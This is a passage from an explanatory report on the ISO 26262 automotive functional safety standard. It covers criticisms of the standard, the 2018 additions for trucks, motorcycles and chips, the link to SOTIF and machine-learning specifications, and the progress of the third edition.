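*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) compares ISO 26262 with DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, which also does not accept software reliability calculations as evidence. Part 6 of ISO 26262 instead recommends working methods, such as a modular architecture, thorough testing and the MISRA C rules, which restrict error-prone features of the C programming language. Evidence that a team followed these methods is a reason to expect fewer errors, but it doesn't show how many remain.

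### Van Eikema Hommes's criticisms

Qi Van Eikema Hommes of the Volpe Center first assessed the standard from the 2009 public draft. *Review and Assessment of the ISO 26262 Draft Road Vehicle* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012) praised the standard's emphasis on safety culture and systems engineering, and its separation of the ASIL from component failure rates. But the paper's criticisms were fundamental, and the 2016 report for NHTSA, which covered the final draft, repeated most of them.

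Reliability is not the same as safety, because a system can be dangerous when every component works as specified and safe when one has failed. For instance, the steering and the brakes might each correctly counteract the same skid and together overcorrect it. FMEA and fault trees concentrate on component failures, and Van Eikema Hommes argues that they give engineers little help in finding such interactions. Both documents suggest System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as an alternative, the search for unsafe commands that the Volpe team also ran on the steering system.

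The standard covers interactions between systems, but only where malfunctioning behaviour causes the hazard. It also allows other methods, including STPA. Using them answers the objection, but it takes extra work, and a team can comply without them.

Van Eikema Hommes similarly argues that the standard substitutes good software engineering for software safety. Well-structured, thoroughly tested code can still implement a dangerous requirement. Citing the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, the 2016 report attributes most software-related accidents to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The report acknowledges that Part 6 requires extensive checks of requirements, including reviews and traceability. These checks can show that the code implements every listed requirement, but they are much less effective at finding requirements that nobody thought of. I think this is the most serious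 criticism, because software has no failure rate that could reveal the problem later.

Van Eikema Hommes also proposed basing the ASIL on severity alone, as DO-178C does for software levels, because estimates of exposure and controllability are subjective. The 2016 report gives the example of adaptive cruise control that fails to slow the car enough on a tight motorway exit. The hazard is S3, but with E2 and C1 it is rated QM. The example is weak for this standard because the radar cannot detect far enough round the bend, which is a performance limit, not a malfunction. Some in the industry objected that ignoring exposure and controllability would raise costs, while others replied that large production volumes would absorb them. Another problem is that a severity-only scale would give the same rating to a fault that endangers people on every drive and one that does so only once a year.

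Another complaint is that the standard covers how to detect and control failures at length but gives little guidance on eliminating hazards from the design. By contrast, the US military standard MIL-STD-882E ranks elimination first, with warnings and training near the bottom.

Van Eikema Hommes was sceptical of the safety case too, because people who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. Independent reviewers may know too little about the design to notice what is missing. In *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard, “Road Vehicles”*, a set of slides for an industry meeting, Van Eikema Hommes (2012) suggested that reviewers do their own hazard analysis instead of checking the company's argument. This seems a better remedy than dropping independence, though it would cost more.

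The 2018 edition partly addressed some of these points. ISO lists new guidance on software safety analysis, software tools and safety-related special characteristics. The guidance on special characteristics responds to the complaint that engineers had little help deciding what to control in the factory. But the ASIL still depends on severity, exposure and controllability, and the standard still defines its subject as hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. The requirement to validate assumptions about drivers is useful, but it falls short of the guidance on designing safe interaction between driver and car that the 2012 review called for.

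### Effects on engineering and on the road

The standard has changed how some companies work. JTEKT built a new hardware process around it, and according to Van Eikema Hommes's slides, General Motors used it for the battery of the Chevrolet Volt. Companies told Van Eikema Hommes that the standard was necessary and fitted mature development processes. They also complained about the paperwork and were not convinced that its software methods were enough to guarantee safety.

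None of this measures whether fewer people are hurt. The companies expected the effects to take time to appear, since the standard covers the whole life of a product. Systems already in development in 2011 were exempt, so for years new cars contained both old and new systems. According to the 2016 report, electronic failures may leave no physical trace, which makes it hard to attribute crashes to them.

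Recall figures are also hard to interpret. A company that gets better at investigating faults may recall more cars, and the electronics have become more complex since 2011. A convincing study would have to compare similar systems developed with and without the standard, using records of faults in service and of how engineers did the work. Carmakers and their suppliers keep much of that information confidential.

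## What did the 2018 edition change, and what is the third edition changing?

The foreword to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) lists fourteen main changes in the second edition. Three added requirements for trucks and buses, requirements for motorcycles (the new Part 12) and guidance for semiconductors (the new Part 11). Most of the others refined existing material. For example, confirmation measures became more "objective oriented", so reviewers now judge whether a document gives convincing evidence of safety as well as whether it meets each requirement. That should discourage box-ticking, but in *Developments in ISO 26262*, a set of slides from January 2024, Ward (2025) still found "tick box" mentalities in the industry.

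### Trucks and buses

Cars normally leave the factory complete, but trucks often leave as base vehicles, and another company, the body builder, adds a tipper, a crane or a refrigerated box. The finished truck may be used on motorways or on building sites.

These differences can affect all three ratings in the HARA. If a fault applies the brakes on one side only, the driver of an empty flatbed may be able to stay in lane, while the same truck with a tall, full tank may roll over. A long-distance truck travels at motorway speed on almost every trip, but a refuse truck rarely does.

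Part 3 now has a clause that requires engineers to consider such variances when they rate hazardous events. Because the highest ASIL applies, the most dangerous combination usually determines how a supplier must develop a shared brake controller, even though many of the trucks that carry it would not need that level.

The HARA excludes the additional risks of transporting goods, according to a note quoted in a report comparing Part 12 with other parts of the standard (ISO, 2022). The note's reason is that measures against these risks are outside the standard's scope. The danger of a petrol fire therefore does not raise the severity of a tanker's brake fault. The weight of the petrol still matters, because it changes how the truck brakes and steers.

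ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* also covers two situations common with trucks: connecting a vehicle to an application outside the standard's scope, and integrating safety-related systems not developed under ISO 26262. A truck-mounted crane built to machinery standards is an example.

### Motorcycles and their own integrity levels

For motorcycles, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 12* (2018) replaces general requirements on safety culture, confirmation measures, the HARA, vehicle testing and safety validation. The other requirements in Parts 2 to 9 apply to motorcycles as they do to cars.

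Engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability as usual, but the result is a Motorcycle Safety Integrity Level (MSIL), from A to D. They then convert the MSIL to an ASIL, which determines the requirements that apply. *Q&A* (Maier-Komor, 2019), an interview with the head of the German delegation for Part 12, describes the conversion as lowering the level by one.

| Result of the motorcycle HARA | Requirements that apply |
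|---|---|
| QM | QM |
| MSIL A | QM |
| MSIL B | ASIL A |
| MSIL C | ASIL B |
| MSIL D | ASIL C |

In a 2023 collection of motorcycle examples, ISO describes an engine that produces too much torque while the rider leans into a bend on a dry country road. The motorcycle may leave its lane and hit an obstacle. If a team rated this event S3, E3 and C3, it would be MSIL C, and the team would follow the requirements for ASIL B. A car hazard with the same ratings would be ASIL C, and no motorcycle hazard leads to ASIL D.

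ISO gives two reasons for the lower levels. The first is that rider training, helmets and road design provide more of the risk reduction for motorcycles than they do for cars. This is reasonable up to a point, but it can count the same protection twice if a team bases its severity ratings on accidents in which most riders wore helmets, because those ratings already include the benefit. The second is that ASIL requirements do not suit the motorcycle industry's current level of technology, and the conversion accommodates what manufacturers worldwide can do. That explains why the industry wanted the change, but it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

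Takahashi, Nakamura and Hasegawa (2016), in *Examination of the Validity of Connections between MSILs and ASILs*, tried to justify the step with numbers. They assumed that people who ride or drive accept current accident rates as the upper limit of tolerable risk in return for economy, convenience and pleasure. They compared the accident risks of motorcycles and other motor vehicles, and found that the difference in risk balanced the difference in permitted hardware failure rates between neighbouring levels.

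The assumption is doubtful. Someone who accepts the risk of falling off a motorcycle has not necessarily accepted the risk of a faulty throttle, and pedestrians face the risk without enjoying the ride. The argument also works best at the top of the scale, because the PMHF limit is ten times higher for ASIL C than for ASIL D but the same for B and C.

Controllability is hard to test on a motorcycle, because an ordinary rider who fails to control a fault may fall. Part 12 therefore introduces expert riders and a controllability classification panel to assess individual situations. Maier-Komor also mentions the lack of reliable statistics on exposure, but considers teams overlooking relevant situations or making invalid assumptions a bigger problem. ISO's examples of what to consider include wheelies, large lean angles and an overloaded luggage case.

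Part 12 also requires less independence from reviewers, which makes the review a weaker safeguard. Anyone who reviews a car's HARA must be independent of the item's developers, its project management and the people who wrote the analysis. A motorcycle's reviewer only has to be independent of the people who wrote it. ISO attributes this difference to the smaller scale of motorcycle development.

### Chips for an unknown vehicle

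A chip maker often designs a microcontroller before knowing which vehicles will use it. The chip maker then has no item from which to identify hazardous events and derive safety goals. It therefore develops the microcontroller as a "safety element out of context", assuming the requirements that a future customer will have.

For example, the chip maker might assume that the chip will help to meet an ASIL D goal, that a separate device will monitor the supply voltage, and that the customer's software will run a self-test at every start. The customer has to check these assumptions against the real design. If the controller has no voltage monitor, the chip maker's figures for detected faults no longer apply.

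The first edition already allowed this approach but said little about chips. *History of ISO 26262* (McLellan, 2018) describes the experience of Kurt Shuler of Arteris, which sells designs for the connections inside chips. Shuler found the first edition very hard to use even for a chip designed from scratch, which is rare. Most chips combine blocks from earlier products with blocks licensed from other companies. Ambiguous wording made engineers overcautious, which created unnecessary work.

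Part 11 explains how these companies can divide the safety work. It also gives guidance on estimating a chip's failure rate, including brief errors when a particle flips a stored bit. It covers how to find shared causes of failure, such as a common clock. Engineers can inject faults into a simulated chip to see whether the safety mechanisms catch them. Separate chapters cover digital, analogue and programmable chips, multi-core processors and sensors.

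Shuler (2019), in *ISO 26262:2018, 2nd Edition*, considers the standard clearer for designs that involve several companies, though Shuler helped write it. Part 11 contains no requirements. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 11* describes its content as possible interpretations of the other parts and allows for different interpretations. A customer who wants a chip maker to follow a particular method must therefore reach an agreement with the chip maker to use it.

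Few people knew both chips and the standard, so Arteris trained all its staff, including executives, as certified functional safety practitioners. Recruiters started calling them after they added the certificate to their online profiles.

### Hardware figures and cybersecurity

The 2018 foreword mentions updated target values for the hardware metrics without giving the old and new figures. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) describes a change in how engineers interpret the PMHF. The new edition promotes the average probability of failure per hour over the item's operational lifetime, a measure that reliability engineers had not commonly used. If F(T) is the probability that random hardware failures violate the safety goal at some point during an operating life of T hours, then

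PMHF = F(T) / T

Averaging matters for latent faults because they accumulate as the car ages. In the invented steering controller from the previous section, latent faults added about 0.6 violations per billion hours, calculated from the probability of a latent fault at the end of the car's life. That probability starts at zero and rises almost steadily, so its average is about half the final value. The average contribution of latent faults is therefore about 0.3 violations per billion hours, and the PMHF is 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour instead of 8.6 × 10⁻⁹. The difference is small here but grows with the number of latent faults and the length of the operating life.

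The second edition added a requirement that companies maintain effective communication channels between their safety and cybersecurity specialists. An annex to Part 2 gives guidance on how the two fields interact. According to Part 12, the specialists should communicate because an attack might violate a safety goal, and because a security requirement might compete with a safety requirement. For example, the time taken to check that a braking command is genuine might be too long for safe braking. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers the methods for analysing attacks.

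### A camera that works as built but misses a pedestrian

The second edition kept the exclusion of nominal performance. Suppose an automatic braking system fails to detect a pedestrian. ISO 26262 applies if a circuit in the camera has failed or a programming error discards the image. If every part works as specified but low sun blinds the camera, the cause is a performance limit, which the standard excludes.

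Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers the second case. McLellan writes that the committee moved material on this subject from ISO 26262 into what became ISO 21448. ISO published that document as a provisional specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as glare, snow or an unusual road layout, that expose a weakness in the design. They then improve the system, restrict where it can operate, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also search for unknown dangerous situations, for instance through simulation and road tests. ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the ASIL, because a level of rigour for avoiding faults doesn't specify how well a camera must perform.

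Separate standards can each use methods suited to their subject, but someone has to combine the results. Ward asks how engineers should manage dependencies and even conflicts between the standards for malfunctions, SOTIF and cybersecurity. For example, a camera that shuts down at the slightest sign of a problem with its image might miss fewer internal faults but leave the driver without automatic braking more often.

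### Why machine learning strains the software part

Part 6 assumes that engineers specify what the software should do, write the code and check it against the specification. In machine learning, they instead train a model on examples, such as thousands of labelled images of pedestrians. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and the training images inevitably leave some cases out.

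In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki pointed out that many of the methods in Part 6 assume conventional programming. One is measuring how much of the code the tests have run. In a simple neural network, nearly every image passes through the same calculations, so a test can run all the code and reveal little about whether the network recognises people. Salay and his colleagues saw an even greater conflict with systems that use one model for everything from camera image to steering command, because ISO 26262 expects engineers to divide a system into components with their own requirements.

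Machine learning also makes it harder to separate the scope of ISO 26262 from that of SOTIF. If a network misses pedestrians in wheelchairs because its training images contained too few, engineers could call this a systematic failure of development, which ISO 26262 covers, or a performance limit, which SOTIF covers.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses both kinds of error in AI components, along with random hardware failures. It adds a safety lifecycle for these components that covers deriving requirements, collecting and checking training data, and monitoring the system in use. Engineers must also build an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document gives them methods to use where those of Part 6 do not work, but it cannot supply the missing specification, and the argument still depends on whether the data represent the roads where the car will drive.

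The document is a publicly available specification, a provisional form that ISO can revise or turn into a full standard. Ward described AI as a fast-moving field with many standards under development, and saw keeping them aligned with ISO 26262 as an open problem.

### The third edition

ISO registered the project for the new Part 10 on 21 October 2024, and the German standards body DIN gives the same start date for several other parts. The comment period on the second working drafts closed on 3 March 2026 for at least four parts. A 12-week ballot on the Draft International Standard (DIS) versions of Parts 5, 8 and 10 opened on 14 October 2026.

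| Part | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|
| 5, 8 and 10 | DIS ballot opened on 14 October 2026 |
| 2 | DIS number assigned, no ballot date given |
| 1, 4, 9 and 11 | Comments on second working draft closed on 3 March 2026 |
| 7 | Comments on second working draft closed, no date given |
| 3, 6 and 12 | Working draft |

The entries for working drafts date from before the October ballot, so ISO may since have put some of these parts to a vote too. The twelve-week ballot that opened on 14 October closes on 6 January 2027, so there is no result yet. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

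The official catalogues contain little information about the content of the third edition. The only visible change is to the title of Part 3, which ISO has changed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The new title matches those of Parts 4, 5 and 6, which cover product development at the system, hardware and software levels, but it doesn't show how much the requirements have changed.

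The published scopes of the draft parts still exclude nominal performance, which suggests that SOTIF will remain separate. This is weak evidence because ISO may have carried the text over. The scope of the new Part 5 still refers to the 2018 editions of Parts 10 and 11.

Ward's slides give a better idea of the problems facing the committee, though they date from the start of the work. One problem is how to define the item. The first edition assumed separate systems such as braking and steering, but newer cars run many functions on a few central computers. Engineers then have to show that a fault in a less critical program, such as one for entertainment, cannot delay a braking command on the same computer.

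Another problem is that manufacturers want to use large existing programs, such as the Linux operating system, whose developers did not follow ISO 26262. Ward thinks the standard's rules for qualifying software components reflect older uses. A separate specification, ISO/PAS 8926, deals with complex existing software, and the committee has to decide how to integrate it. According to the *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) by Omnex, a training company, Part 6 attracted the most comments on an early draft, about 300.

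UL, a certification company, was more specific in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024). It expected the committee to adapt Part 6 to machine learning and add guidance on training data. It also wanted the standard to cover predictive maintenance, which detects parts that are wearing out before they fail, and systems that keep working after a fault. These are forecasts, not confirmed changes. ISO/PAS 8800 has since covered much of the machine learning material, but in July 2026 Omnex still listed AI validation among the gaps the committee needed to address.

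Forecasts of the publication date also differ. UL expected 2027, and Ward expected the last quarter of that year. Omnex predicted the second quarter of 2028, but it also expected the DIS in late 2027, about a year later than the ballot actually opened. The earlier ballot makes publication in late 2027 look possible, but the first edition took 28 months from public draft to publication. The same interval would put the third edition in February 2029.
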